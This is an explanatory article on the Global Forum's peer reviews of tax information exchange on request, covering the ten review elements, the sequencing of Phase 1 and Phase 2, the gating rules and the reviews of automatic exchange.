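# Global Forum peer reviews of tax information exchange, and their use as a model for AI treaties

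## Exchange of tax information and the body that reviews it

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes has more than 170 member jurisdictions, including both sovereign states and territories with their own tax law, such as the Cayman Islands. Members have promised to supply one another's tax authorities with information on request, and since 2010 they have reviewed each other to check whether they keep that promise. A full review covers a jurisdiction's laws and conduct and ends in a published report with a grade. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, hosts the forum's staff. The reviews are also relevant to other agreements, such as those on artificial intelligence, in which the parties cannot easily see whether the others are doing what they promised.

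### Why tax offices ask each other for information

Many countries tax their residents on income from anywhere in the world, but their tax offices cannot compel evidence from abroad. Suppose that a resident of France keeps money in a Cayman Islands bank through a company registered there. French officials can question the resident but cannot order the bank to hand over its records. If the resident declares nothing, the officials may have no evidence to check the tax return against. According to the OECD's introductory web page, *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*, globalisation has made it steadily easier for taxpayers to move their financial affairs abroad, and some use this to hide them. Because the owners conceal this wealth, estimates of its size vary.

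Exchange on request lets a tax authority obtain records held in another jurisdiction. Each jurisdiction names a "competent authority", usually an office in its tax administration or finance ministry, to deal with its foreign counterparts. In the example, the French authority writes to the Cayman one, identifies the person under investigation, states the tax and the years at issue, and explains why it thinks the records are in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman authority checks the request against the agreement between the two jurisdictions. It then uses its own legal powers to obtain the records from the bank or the company, and sends them to France, which must keep them confidential.

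According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025), 139 jurisdictions reported taking part in exchanges of this kind in 2024, and the requests concerned at least 32,000 taxpayers. The OECD puts the additional revenue identified through exchange of information at EUR 135 billion or more. That total includes revenue from voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore investigations, so it does not measure what requests alone bring in.

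Under automatic exchange, by contrast, tax authorities send each other a fixed set of data on non-residents' accounts every year, in bulk and without a request. This complements exchange on request. The OECD's *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes on Transparency* (2025) reports that jurisdictions have made more requests since automatic exchange began, because the bulk data help them detect suspicious accounts and they can then request the evidence for a case.

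### The legal instruments and the limits of a request

A competent authority needs a legal basis before it can pass a customer's bank records to a foreign government. Three instruments provide most of these legal bases. A tax information exchange agreement is a treaty, normally between two jurisdictions, that deals only with exchange of information. The OECD's model text for it dates from 2002, and it suits jurisdictions that don't need a full tax treaty with each other, for instance because one of them levies no income tax. Article 26 of the OECD Model Tax Convention is the equivalent clause for broader treaties, in which two states agree not to tax the same income twice. The third instrument, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters (the multilateral convention), allows a jurisdiction that joins it to exchange information with the other parties without negotiating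 a separate treaty with each. By November 2021 it had 144 participating jurisdictions, and the worldwide network had grown to more than 7,700 exchange relationships, according to the OECD's *2021 Global Forum plenary meeting* (2021).

All of these instruments require the requested information to be "foreseeably relevant" to the administration or enforcement of the requesting party's tax laws. Under the OECD's commentary on Article 26, information meets this test if there is a reasonable possibility, at the time of the request, that it will be relevant, even if it later turns out not to be. A stricter test would block many honest requests, because a tax office often cannot know what a bank statement will show until it has read it.

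Once a request passes, the authority that receives it has few grounds for refusal. The OECD's *Handbook for Peer Reviews on Transparency and Exchange of Information on Request* (2023) states that the duty covers bank information and information held by fiduciaries, such as trustees. An authority may not refuse on the basis that it has no use for the information in collecting its own taxes (the lack of a "domestic tax interest") or that the taxpayer's conduct would not be a crime under its own law (the "dual criminality" principle).

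The standard does exclude fishing expeditions, which are speculative requests with no apparent link to any inquiry. An example would be a demand for the names of all French residents with accounts at Cayman banks, made only because such accounts probably exist. The exclusion is reasonable because the authority that receives a request has to spend staff time and compel private firms to hand over information, all to help another government collect tax. That is hard to justify to its own courts and citizens unless there is a case to investigate. The exclusion also protects account holders, many of whom will have declared everything, from having their information passed to a foreign government without any ground for suspicion.

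A request need not name anyone, however. Since the OECD revised Article 26 and its commentary in 2012, the standard has expressly covered "group requests" about taxpayers whom the requesting authority cannot identify individually, provided that it shows the information is foreseeably relevant. For example, an authority that has found several clients of one bank using the same product to evade tax might ask who else bought it. The line between such a request and a fishing expedition is a matter of judgement, and competent authorities still discuss it. The application of foreseeable relevance was on the agenda when they met in Kotor, Montenegro, in October 2026 (Brodie 2026, *International tax transparency*). Because the line is unclear, an authority that does not want to help can describe a sound request as a fishing expedition, and the text of the agreement will not by itself settle who is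 right.

### The restructuring of 2009

The Global Forum began in 2000 as a much looser body. It came out of the OECD's work on "non-cooperative jurisdictions", those that would not share tax information, and its original members were OECD countries and jurisdictions that had agreed to share it, according to the Addis Tax Initiative's *OECD Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*. These members worked out the 2002 model agreement. From 2006 the forum also published annual assessments of the legal and administrative frameworks of more than 80 countries, though by the OECD's account it did not meet between 2005 and September 2009.

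The financial crisis gave tax information exchange a political weight it had lacked. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, declared that ["the era of banking secrecy is over"]. Within months, the G20's finance ministers reported that all 87 jurisdictions covered by the forum had committed to its standard. In a statement excerpted by the OECD, they described this as part of unprecedented progress.

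*BFSB's Move to Greater Transparency and International Cooperation in Tax Matters* (2009), a notice from the Bahamas Financial Services Board, an industry body, reported a complaint by Ángel Gurría, then the OECD's secretary-general, that some jurisdictions had still not delivered on commitments they made long before. A government can sign an agreement to exchange information even if its companies keep no records of their owners, its competent authority lacks the power to obtain those records, or nobody there answers requests. When a request goes unanswered, the only outsiders who know are the officials who sent it, and they cannot tell whether other countries have fared any better. Checking compliance therefore required someone to collect the experiences of different countries and examine practice as well as law.

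Representatives of about 70 jurisdictions met in Mexico on 1 and 2 September 2009 and agreed to do this. They set up a Peer Review Group to examine each jurisdiction's legal and administrative framework and how it applied the standard in practice, according to an OECD release reprinted as BFSB's *OECD Global Forum Consolidates Tax Evasion Revolution* (2009). The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, formally established the restructured forum on 17 September, as Monica Bhatia recounts in *How the peer review process is enhancing tax co-operation throughout the world*, written while she headed the forum's secretariat. This is presumably why the OECD's *Who we are* gives 2009 as the year the forum was founded.

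The restructuring put members on an equal footing, so a small financial centre formally had the same voice as the large economies that had been pressing it to share tax information. Every member, including the large economies, accepted a duty to undergo review. The OECD notes that the forum can also review non-members it considers relevant to its work. Without that power, a financial centre could attract hidden money by staying outside the forum. The forum identified one such non-member in 2021 and, according to the OECD's *16th Global Forum plenary meeting* (2023), none in 2023.

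### Review by peers

In a peer review, officials assess another state, and their own governments undergo the same procedure. Two assessors from member jurisdictions, with help from the secretariat, examine the jurisdiction under review against ten requirements and draft a report. An independent inspectorate could do much of this, but it would lack the experience of having sent requests and waited for the answers. The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) describes peers as "uniquely placed" to know how well exchange with a jurisdiction works. For that report, 53 members supplied more than 800 pieces of input on their dealings with the jurisdictions concerned.

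Peer review can be biased because an assessor's government may compete with the reviewed jurisdiction for the same financial business, or may expect its own review next year and want reviews to be lenient. Reviewers also cannot compel a jurisdiction to change its laws. In its 2023 handbook, the OECD attributes the effectiveness of the reviews partly to the dialogue between governments during a review and partly to publication, which exposes the findings to public scrutiny and domestic opinion.

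The body most similar to the Global Forum is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and whose members also assess one another. When the Global Forum revised its requirements in 2015, it drew on the FATF's work, at the G20's request, and added a requirement for information on beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control a company, trust or account. The FATF writes the standards that it assesses, whereas the standard for exchange on request, which the Global Forum assesses, comes mainly from the OECD's model texts.

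### Organs, membership and mandate

The plenary, in which every member has a seat, meets once a year and is the forum's only decision-making body. It decides by consensus, or in some cases by consensus minus one, so that no single member can block a decision. The OECD's *Our structure* lists several smaller groups that prepare the plenary's decisions. The Steering Group, with 20 members, guides the forum's future work. The Peer Review Group, with 30 members, discusses and approves the review reports before they go to the full membership for adoption. It was renamed the Peer Review and Monitoring Group in January 2025, when it took on new monitoring tasks. Both groups meet three or four times a year. The secretariat, a permanent staff at the OECD in Paris, supports the assessors, organises the meetings and trains tax officials in member jurisdictions.

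How far members are on an equal footing depends partly on who sits in the smaller groups. A Belgian official chairs the Peer Review and Monitoring Group, and its four vice-chairs come from the Cayman Islands, India, Morocco and the United States.

The Global Forum has 174 members by the highest of the OECD's current counts, up from 163 in late 2021. They include all OECD and G20 countries and the main financial centres, but most are developing countries. Many of the newer members have sent or received few requests for information, which leaves little practice to assess, so the forum has had to adapt its reviews.

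The forum's mandate has always run for a limited term. In 2014 the members extended it to the end of 2020, and in 2021 they extended it again, from the start of 2023 to 31 December 2025, the end date also given in the 2023 handbook. The forum has kept working since then without a visible break. In February 2026 the OECD's *Maria José Garde from Spain appointed new Head of the Global Forum* (2026) announced a new head of secretariat and described the forum, in the present tense, as having a mandate to ensure that jurisdictions adhere to and effectively implement the standards on exchange of information, both on request and automatic. The members have evidently renewed the mandate in some form, although the OECD's current descriptions of the forum give no new end date. The next plenary is in Uganda in December 2026, according to the OECD's *Global Forum plenary meetings*.

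## The ten elements against which states are reviewed

Reviewers assess every jurisdiction against the terms of reference, a document that breaks the standard for exchange on request into ten elements. The Global Forum agreed on the first version in 2009, and its text appears in the OECD's *Implementing the Tax Transparency Standards* (2010). Reviewers used that version for the first round of reviews, from 2010 to 2016. Since then they have used a revised version, printed in the OECD's *Exchange of Information on Request* (2016).

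Both versions rest on the same reasoning. A jurisdiction can answer a request only if the information exists, its competent authority can obtain it, and there is a legal basis and a working routine for sending it abroad. Elements A.1 to A.3 therefore cover the availability of information, B.1 and B.2 cover access to it, and C.1 to C.5 cover its exchange.

In a hypothetical case, the tax office of State R is auditing a resident it suspects is the hidden owner of Company X in State S. It asks the competent authority of State S who owns the company, and for the company's bank statements for the last three years. Many things could stop this request, and the elements deal with them in turn.

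### Information that must exist

State S can name the owner of Company X only if somebody has recorded who it is. Element A.1 therefore requires each jurisdiction to ensure that its competent authority can find out who owns companies, partnerships, trusts, foundations and similar bodies. This includes the legal owners, who hold the shares in their own names, and, since 2016, the beneficial owners. The terms of reference adopt the FATF's definition, under which a beneficial owner may own or control the entity through a chain of other companies, or control it by means other than ownership. Suppose a second company holds the shares in Company X, and a lawyer holds the second company's shares on behalf of the resident of State R. The second company is then the legal owner of Company X, and the resident is the beneficial owner. For a trust, the authority must be able to identify the settlor who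 put in the assets, the trustees, any protector who supervises them, the beneficiaries, and anyone else with ultimate control.

Bearer shares could stop the request at this point. A bearer share belongs to whoever holds the paper certificate, so it can change hands without being entered in a register. State S could then honestly reply that it does not know who owns Company X. The terms of reference do not ban bearer shares, but a jurisdiction that allows them must have some way of identifying the holders, for example by making them deposit the certificates with a recognised custodian. Nominees, who hold shares in their own name for someone else, can cause a similar problem. Antigua News Room's *Antigua and Barbuda Rated 'Largely Compliant'* reports that the country needed to improve the availability of ownership information for some entities, because nominee arrangements could conceal the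 real owner of the shares.

Beneficial ownership is now the largest single source of criticism. The OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results* (2026) examines 217 recommendations that reviewers had made to 39 jurisdictions. Of these, 99 concern beneficial ownership, including 81 under A.1. Slightly more of the 99 concern practice (52) than law (47). A government can pass a law on beneficial owners fairly quickly, but it takes longer to make thousands of companies report them and to check that the reports are true. The OECD cites Austria as a jurisdiction that has managed this. Its register, set up in 2018, covers 96% of the country's legal entities and arrangements. Entities must verify their entries at least once a year and report any change they know of within four weeks. Banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties must report discrepancies they find.

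Companies that have stopped trading are a particular problem. A company that no longer does business or files returns in a state, but still exists in law, can own a bank account or a house abroad. The authorities may have lost track of it, and jurisdictions have struggled to answer requests about such companies. The 2026 results include 16 recommendations on inactive entities, made to eight jurisdictions, and the OECD considered none of them resolved.

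Responsibility is less clear when a company has links with more than one jurisdiction. If Company X was formed under the law of State T but has its headquarters in State S, State T must ensure that information on the company's legal and beneficial owners is available. State S must do the same for the legal owners, but for the beneficial owners only to the extent that the company deals with a bank or other service provider that has anti-money-laundering obligations.

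Element A.2 requires reliable accounting records for the same range of entities. The records must explain all transactions correctly, make it possible to work out the entity's financial position with reasonable accuracy at any time, and allow someone to prepare financial statements. They must include underlying documents such as invoices and contracts. State R has not asked for these yet but may well do so. If the bank statements show a large payment to an unknown firm, the tax office will need the invoice to judge whether the payment was a real business expense.

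A typical failure under A.2 is to let companies keep their books abroad without requiring anyone in the jurisdiction to produce them. The competent authority then has a right to records it cannot obtain. One remedy the OECD mentions is to make each company appoint a person in the jurisdiction who controls the records and can hand them over on demand. Another is to require companies to get permission before moving their records abroad, on conditions that guarantee quick access.

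Under element A.3, bank information must be available for all account-holders. This includes transaction records and, since 2016, the identity of the legal and beneficial owners of each account. A bank falls short if it knows that its customer is Company X but has never established who ultimately owns or controls the company. Bank records have this gap less often than company records do, and account for only 18 of the 99 recommendations on beneficial ownership. Anti-money-laundering rules had already made most banks familiar with beneficial ownership.

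### Powers to obtain it, and the taxpayer's rights

The competent authority of State S also needs the power to demand this information. Element B.1 requires that this power extend to anyone in the jurisdiction who possesses or controls the information. Control includes the legal right to obtain documents that someone else holds, so a director of Company X cannot refuse merely because the documents are in an accountant's office. The authority must also be able to compel people who will not cooperate, and to use its powers even when State S has no interest of its own in the tax.

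Bank secrecy is the classic obstacle under B.1. If the law of State S forbids banks to show customers' records to tax officials, State R cannot get Company X's statements, even though they exist. A milder restriction lets officials obtain bank records, but only for domestic audits. Reviewers found restrictions of both kinds in the first round. The OECD's 2025 handbook gives the inability to obtain bank information as an example of a fundamental deficiency, one that may widely prevent exchange.

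Element B.2 concerns the rights of the people whose records the authority collects. Many legal systems give them notice or a right of appeal, and the standard accepts this as long as it does not unduly prevent or delay exchange. If the law of State S obliges the authority to notify the owner of Company X before it sends anything, he learns that State R is investigating him and can empty the account before the statements arrive. The law must therefore allow exceptions to prior notice, notably when the request is very urgent or when notice would probably undermine the investigation. In the first round, reviewers criticised jurisdictions that had no such exception, even where they had found no case in which notice had done harm. Such harm is hard to observe, because a tax office that expects its suspect to be warned may simply not send the request.

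### A basis and a practice for sending it

The competent authority of State S may hold the statements but have no legal power to send them. Under element C.1, an agreement between the two states must allow exchange of all foreseeably relevant information, in civil as well as criminal tax matters, and about anyone, including people who live in neither state. It may not let a state refuse a request just because a bank or a nominee holds the information. The agreement must also be in force, and domestic law must give effect to it. A state would fall short, for example, if its ministers had signed a treaty that its parliament never ratified. It would also fall short if a treaty promised bank statements that a domestic secrecy law still protected, so a defect under B.1 usually leads to criticism under C.1 as well.

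An agreement with the right wording can still fail if officials interpret it too narrowly. In June 2026 the Global Forum recommended that Ireland exchange information once the requesting authority has explained that the information has a reasonable possibility of being relevant to its investigation. The recommendation followed a complaint from another member, according to the OECD's 2026 results.

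Element C.2 requires a jurisdiction's network of agreements to cover all "relevant partners", which means every jurisdiction that is interested in an agreement. The terms of reference expressly rule out meeting this requirement by signing agreements only with countries whose residents never use the jurisdiction's banks. If State R has no agreement with State S, its request for information fails for now, but it can ask for an agreement, and State S should accept without insisting on additional conditions. If State R is a party to the multilateral convention, State S can meet the requirement by joining too, though the standard does not require it to do so. A refusal to negotiate, particularly with a country that can reasonably expect to need the information, may indicate a lack of commitment to the standard, and members should bring it to the attention of the Peer Review Group.

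Element C.3 protects the information once State R has received it. State R may disclose the bank statements only to people and bodies, including courts, that are concerned with assessing, collecting or enforcing the taxes in question or deciding appeals about them. State S must also keep the request confidential, because it contains sensitive material, such as State R's grounds for suspecting its resident. State S can fall short of this duty by revealing too much of the request while gathering the information. The 2026 results mention a jurisdiction whose reviewers had recommended that it disclose as little information as possible in its summonses to people who hold records.

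Element C.4 lets the requested jurisdiction, State S, withhold trade, business or professional secrets, communications covered by attorney-client privilege, and anything whose disclosure would be contrary to public policy. The usual worry is that this protection is too wide. If a lawyer who only holds shares for a client could claim privilege over the client's name, anyone could hide their ownership of a company by hiring a lawyer. Reviewers therefore recommended that several jurisdictions monitor whether privilege was hindering exchange. The OECD has since dropped the recommendation in five cases, because the jurisdictions could show that privilege had caused no difficulty in practice.

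The last element, C.5, concerns how well the system works from day to day. A jurisdiction should be able to supply the information within 90 days or else report on the status of the request. It needs enough staff and suitable procedures, and it may not attach unreasonable conditions to its help. The typical failures are late replies and silence. The 39 jurisdictions in the 2026 results received 18,493 requests in 2023 and 2024. On average they answered 70% within 90 days and another 14% within six months. When they missed the 90-day mark, they sent a status update in 74% of cases, and only 11 jurisdictions always did so. An update takes little effort and helps State R decide whether to wait or look elsewhere. It does not help the auditor much if the statements arrive after the time limit for reassessing the tax, so reviewers also have to consider how long the final answers take.

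### From the 2010 version to the 2016 version

The revision kept the ten elements but changed much of what they contain. The table below sets out the main differences.

| Subject | 2010 version | 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Legal owners, people behind nominees, and the links in an ownership chain | The same, plus the beneficial owners of entities and bank accounts |
| Group requests | No mention | Covered, if the requesting authority demonstrates foreseeable relevance |
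| Keeping of records | At least five years for accounting records; no fixed period for other records | At least five years for ownership, accounting and bank records, even if the entity no longer exists |
| Enforcement of record-keeping | An explicit duty for ownership information | A duty for all information under part A, with monitoring |
| Notice to the taxpayer | Exceptions to notice before the exchange | Exceptions also to notice at a set time after the exchange |
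| Element C.5 | Timely replies | Timely replies of good quality, and requests of good quality |

Beneficial ownership was the most demanding addition. Under the 2010 version, State S could comply by knowing the legal owners of Company X and anyone for whom they acted as nominees. Under the new requirement, it also had to identify anyone who owned no shares but controlled the company in some other way. Because the FATF developed the concept for purposes other than tax, the terms of reference warn assessors not to apply the FATF's material further than effective exchange of tax information requires.

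The 2016 version also added group requests. If State R's audit shows that the firm which set up Company X sold similar companies to other clients to conceal income, State R can now ask State S for the names of all State R residents who bought one. It must show that the information is foreseeably relevant and would help determine whether the members of the group had complied with the tax law. For a request about one unnamed taxpayer, the authority must supply enough other information to identify the person, such as an account number.

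The rule on records is meant to stop people from defeating an inquiry by simply closing the company down. If the owner of Company X dissolves it in 2025 and State R asks about it in 2027, the 2010 version gave State R a claim to the accounts, but it set only a "reasonable period" for keeping ownership and bank records. The 2016 version requires all these records to be kept for at least five years, normally counted from the end of the tax year, calendar year or accounting period to which they relate. Governments that dissolve inactive companies to tidy their registers remove the risk that someone will use those companies, but they must still preserve the information for five years after the dissolution.

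Under the 2010 version, element C.5 covered only the information that a jurisdiction provides, but it now also covers the requests that a jurisdiction sends. This is fairer to jurisdictions that mostly receive requests, because a vague or incomplete request causes delays they would otherwise be blamed for. It also means that large economies, which tend to send the requests, are reviewed on how well they do so. France, for example, received a recommendation to provide clarifications to its treaty partners in good time, after another member had raised a problem with French requests. Jurisdictions have no duty to send requests. As the OECD's 2025 handbook notes, a jurisdiction without an income tax may not need foreign tax information, and reviewers should not hold that against it.

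The Global Forum applied the new requirements to the whole of each three-year review period, even where part of it came before the change. The only exception was group requests, which had their own transition rule. Reviewers could still take the timing into account, for instance where a jurisdiction had failed to meet a new requirement in a few early cases and had since changed its law.

### How a promise became a set of checks

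The treaties commit each party to provide information that is foreseeably relevant to the other's taxes. That wording is too brief to inspect a jurisdiction against, and a jurisdiction that receives no requests can claim perfect compliance. The terms of reference therefore list what must already be in place for an exchange to succeed. Before any request arrives, the law must require Company X to record its owners, and officials must have the power to question its bank. Reviewers can check these conditions even if State S has never received a request.

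The 2010 version divided the ten elements into 31 numbered sub-requirements. The 2016 version has 29, because two, on enforcement and record retention, were moved into the general introduction to part A. Much of the detail came from outside the main treaty texts. For example, the OECD's 2002 model agreement does not refer to accounting information, so a joint group of officials from OECD and other jurisdictions worked out what reliable accounts must contain, and the Global Forum approved its report in 2005. The group included the Cayman Islands, Jersey and Panama, alongside France, Germany and the United States. Financial centres had therefore helped to write requirements that they would later have to meet, which probably made the rules easier to accept.

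Some sub-requirements are fairly simple to check, such as whether a treaty is in force or whether the law requires companies to keep records for five years. Others contain words such as "unduly", "effective" and "reasonable", which leave a good deal to the reviewers' judgement. The clearest example is the requirement in the terms of reference to take "all reasonable measures" to make information on trusts available. Someone can create a trust under the law of State S while the trustee, the assets and the beneficiaries are all elsewhere, and then nobody in State S may know anything about it. The 2010 version included a note that the Global Forum should re-examine what measures were reasonable. According to the OECD's 2025 handbook, the outcome was that reviewers should decide in the light of each jurisdiction's circumstances, looking at all of its measures together.

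The requirements also tend to specify a result and leave the method open. For example, a custodian for bearer shares is "one possibility among others", and a jurisdiction may use any other arrangement that identifies the holders. This suits a forum whose members have very different legal systems, but it makes the review harder because assessors have to work out whether an unfamiliar arrangement achieves the same result.

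### What the standard leaves out

None of the ten elements concerns the level of tax. State S can be fully compliant whether it taxes companies at 30% or not at all, as long as it helps State R apply State R's own tax law. A good review is therefore not evidence that a jurisdiction has stopped attracting foreign money with low taxes.

The standard also does not require a public register of owners. Ownership information must be available to the competent authority, but it can come from a government register, the company itself, or a bank or other firm that had to identify its customer under anti-money-laundering rules. Many jurisdictions now use more than one source, and several have introduced registers. The standard gives journalists and ordinary citizens no right to see the information, because the "transparency" in the forum's name means transparency towards tax authorities. The OECD's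 *The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2012) describes the standard as a balance between privacy and the enforcement of tax law.

The reviews also cover less than the treaties they are based on. Article 26 allows automatic exchange and spontaneous exchange, in which one authority sends another information it has not asked for, but neither is part of the standard for exchange on request. Many agreements cover indirect taxes such as value added tax, but reviewers examine only direct taxes such as income tax. To include indirect taxes, they would also have to assess further legal powers and, in many jurisdictions, a separate office. Finally, the elements do not cover what State R does with a satisfactory answer. If its tax office receives the owner's name and three years of bank statements and then drops the case, State S has still met the standard.

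## Phase 1 on the law and Phase 2 on practice

Most of the ten elements have a legal side and a practical side. The law of State S may oblige Company X to record its owners, but this does not help State R if the company ignores the law and nobody checks. The Global Forum therefore assesses the two sides separately. Phase 1 covers a jurisdiction's laws, regulations and agreements, and Phase 2 covers how they work in practice. A combined review does both at once. The forum has changed the order and spacing of the phases several times since 2010, which affects how soon other countries learn whether a jurisdiction answers requests.

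### What each phase can show

In Phase 1 the assessors read statutes and treaties and decide, for each element, whether the legal requirements are in place, need improvement or are not in place. They can do this at a desk, and they can find gaps that have not yet shown up in practice. Suppose State S exempts one kind of partnership from keeping accounts. An assessor can find the exemption by reading the law, even if no foreign tax office has ever asked about such a partnership, and a tax evader's adviser can find it just as easily.

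Phase 1 cannot show whether companies obey the law or whether officials use their powers. It also leaves out element C.5, on the timeliness and quality of requests and replies. According to the OECD's *Note on assessment criteria for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021), assessors cannot decide from the law whether C.5 is in place, because it concerns practice. A government can write a 90-day deadline into a statute, for example, but assessors have to look at how officials handle real requests to see whether they meet it.

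In Phase 2 the assessors look at how the jurisdiction handled the requests it received. If it received few or none, they assess whether its system has a sufficient basis to work when requests do arrive. This evidence is also limited, since it normally covers three years and depends on what other countries asked for. If every request in those years concerned a bank account, the assessors will learn little about how well the jurisdiction can obtain the records of a trust.

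The first-round results in the OECD's *Phase 1 and Phase 2 Reviews (as of October 2015)* (2015) show that law and practice could differ widely. Anguilla, Curaçao, Finland and France each had in place all nine elements that Phase 1 covered. Finland and France received the top overall grade, Compliant, but Anguilla and Curaçao were only Partially Compliant, the third of four grades. Both fell short in practice on ownership information, accounting records and powers of access. Ghana also had all nine elements in place in law, and its weakest result was on C.5, the only element that Phase 1 had not covered.

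### The interval in the first round

In the first round, most jurisdictions went through the two phases one to three years apart, so a government received a public list of the defects in its law and had time to correct them before assessors judged its practice. In Phase 2, the assessors took improvements into account and counted a failure to make them against the jurisdiction. Belgium, for example, had a supplementary review of its law as well as the two phases, and ended with all nine legal elements in place and an overall grade of Compliant.

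The Phase 2 assessors generally kept the Phase 1 findings if the law had not changed and no practical problem had arisen. They reopened a finding only if the earlier analysis contained a clear error or omission, or if practice had revealed a significant gap it had missed. The OECD attributes this restraint partly to the need for consistency between jurisdictions reviewed in two steps and those reviewed in one.

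Jurisdictions with long experience of exchanging information, including Australia, China and France, had combined reviews. They already had enough practice to examine, so the forum had less reason to wait. However, they had no time between the two phases to fix their laws. Canada's combined review found that its law on ownership information needed improvement, and its practice on the same element received the second-highest rating.

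Experience was one route to a combined review, and volunteering was another. In March 2010 the Government of Jersey (2010) announced that several countries, including Jersey, had volunteered to combine the phases. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, complained in its *Tax Justice Briefing* (2012) that it was unclear who received a combined review and why. By early 2013 the forum had adopted 79 Phase 1 reviews and 20 combined ones, according to Bhatia.

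In the first round, the forum assessed 125 jurisdictions and published more than 250 reports, including supplementary ones. According to the OECD's 2025 handbook, it adopted final ratings for 119 of the jurisdictions. The other six could not undergo Phase 2.

### The gate between the phases

A jurisdiction could normally proceed to Phase 2 even if parts of its law needed improvement. The Peer Review Group held it back only if it lacked elements that were crucial to effective exchange. In the first round, this generally meant that at least two of the following five were not in place:

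- A.1, ownership information
- A.2, accounting records
- B.1, powers to obtain information
- C.1, agreements that allow effective exchange
- C.2, a network covering all relevant partners

Such a gate makes sense because an authority that has no power to obtain bank statements cannot supply them, however willing its officials are. Assessors sent to study its practice would mostly confirm what Phase 1 had already established.

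The Tax Justice Network also objected in 2012 that the criteria for moving to Phase 2 were not transparent, but the results published later were at least consistent. The OECD's table for October 2015 lists 34 jurisdictions that had undergone only Phase 1. The eight that could not move to Phase 2 each had two or more of the five elements not in place. Of the 26 that could, nine had one element not in place and none had more.

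A single defect in the law could still meet the test of "two or more" and block a jurisdiction, because a lack of access to bank information under B.1 usually counts against it under C.1 as well. Seven of the eight blocked jurisdictions did not have B.1 in place, and all seven also lacked C.1. For one of them, these were the only two of the five elements not in place.

A blocked jurisdiction could change its law and ask for a supplementary review. If the result was good enough, it moved on to Phase 2. Eight of the 26 jurisdictions that could proceed in October 2015 had undergone such a review. The Global Forum (2012) also noted in a report to the G20 that G20 leaders had urged jurisdictions to correct their deficiencies, and had singled out those that did not qualify for Phase 2.

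Because of the gate, a government that did nothing would never have its practice examined and might never receive a bad grade. The forum dealt with this by giving an overall rating of Non-Compliant, the lowest grade, to jurisdictions that left crucial gaps open. Two of the eight had received it by October 2015, more than two years after their Phase 1 reviews, with no ratings for individual elements.

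The OECD's *Methodology for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021) describes a more detailed procedure for the second round. If a jurisdiction blocked in the first round was still blocked one year after its Phase 1 report was published, the forum invited it to show progress within six months. If it did not respond, or had done too little, the forum deemed it Non-Compliant. Its full review stayed on the schedule in either case. The forum has since assessed all the jurisdictions it blocked in the first round.

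### Combined reviews since 2016, and the exceptions

Combined reviews became the general rule when the second round began in 2016. By then the forum had reviewed almost all its members once, and most had considerable experience of exchange, so there was little reason to review the law separately and leave practice for later. Combined reviews also let assessors revisit any legal issue from the first round, although the OECD's assessment note tells them to concentrate on issues that have had a clear effect in practice.

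Separate phases returned in 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented assessors from travelling. In May the forum postponed by six months all reviews that were about to start, and in December it adopted special rules. Under these rules, assessors who could not visit a jurisdiction worked remotely for two months, covering both law and practice. If a visit was still impossible and they felt they needed one, they completed a Phase 1 report and left Phase 2 for later. They could still share their first impressions of the jurisdiction's practice with it separately, so that it could start addressing any problems.

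The second exception dates from 2021 and is still in force. For members that have received few or no requests, the forum can hold a Phase 1 review first and wait for some practice to accumulate. The OECD's methodology gives around ten requests over three years as a guide, but sets no fixed threshold. The number of taxpayers, the sums involved and any requests the member has sent also matter. So does the complexity of the requests, because ten difficult ones about chains of companies may be a better test of an authority than 30 requests to confirm an address.

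The Steering Group recommends which form of review to use, after the secretariat has consulted the jurisdiction. It can also propose a delay of three to six months if requests have recently increased. Every member of the forum then has three weeks to object to a two-phase review or a delay. If even one member still objects after an exchange of views, the full review goes ahead as planned. A country that has received poor answers to its requests can therefore stop the forum from postponing the examination of practice.

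After a Phase 1 review, two time limits apply:

- **Four years for practice.** Phase 2 normally starts once the jurisdiction has enough experience of exchange, and at the latest four years after the launch of Phase 1. The Steering Group may bring it forward, for instance if the jurisdiction has repaired its law, or postpone it to take in more recent practice.
- **Two years for crucial gaps.** A jurisdiction that lacks crucial elements must show substantial progress within two years of the adoption of its Phase 1 report. Otherwise it receives an overall rating of Non-Compliant and cannot enter Phase 2 until it makes that progress, even if it has plenty of experience by then.

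Eswatini and Jordan, whose reports appeared in November 2025, are recent examples of the two-phase procedure. The trade publication RegFollower (2025) reported that both had limited involvement in exchange on request.

An authority may receive few requests in four years, which leaves assessors little practice to judge. They usually recommend that the jurisdiction monitor how its system works, which generally leads to a rating of Largely Compliant, the second-highest grade, for an important element. Monitoring for 12 to 18 months is normally enough to show whether the system functions. But a jurisdiction cannot control how many requests it receives, and it would be harsh to mark it down indefinitely for receiving few. The assessment note therefore allows a Compliant rating if demand has stayed low and the authority has the capacity to meet it. This is fair to the jurisdiction, but such a rating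 gives less assurance to a country that suddenly needs to send 50 requests.

### Automatic exchange

The Global Forum also carried out its reviews of automatic exchange, the yearly bulk transfer of account data, in stages. In 2014 it asked its members, except developing countries without a financial centre, to commit to starting these transfers in 2017 or 2018. The OECD's *The framework for the full AEOI reviews* divides their obligations into three core requirements. Banks and other financial institutions must identify the accounts of foreign residents and report them to their own tax authority. That authority must send the data to its partners in the right form and on time. Every jurisdiction must protect the data it receives and use them only as the exchange agreement allows.

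For the first two requirements, the framework separates the legal basis from effectiveness in practice. For example, a jurisdiction must have rules specifying which accounts banks must report, and it must check periodically that the banks apply them.

A full assessment at the outset would have delayed the reviews, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2021* (2021). The forum therefore published its conclusions on the law first, for 100 jurisdictions in the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2020* (2020) and for 102 a year later. It published ratings of effectiveness in practice on 9 November 2022 (RegFollower, 2022), about five years after the first jurisdictions began exchanging data.

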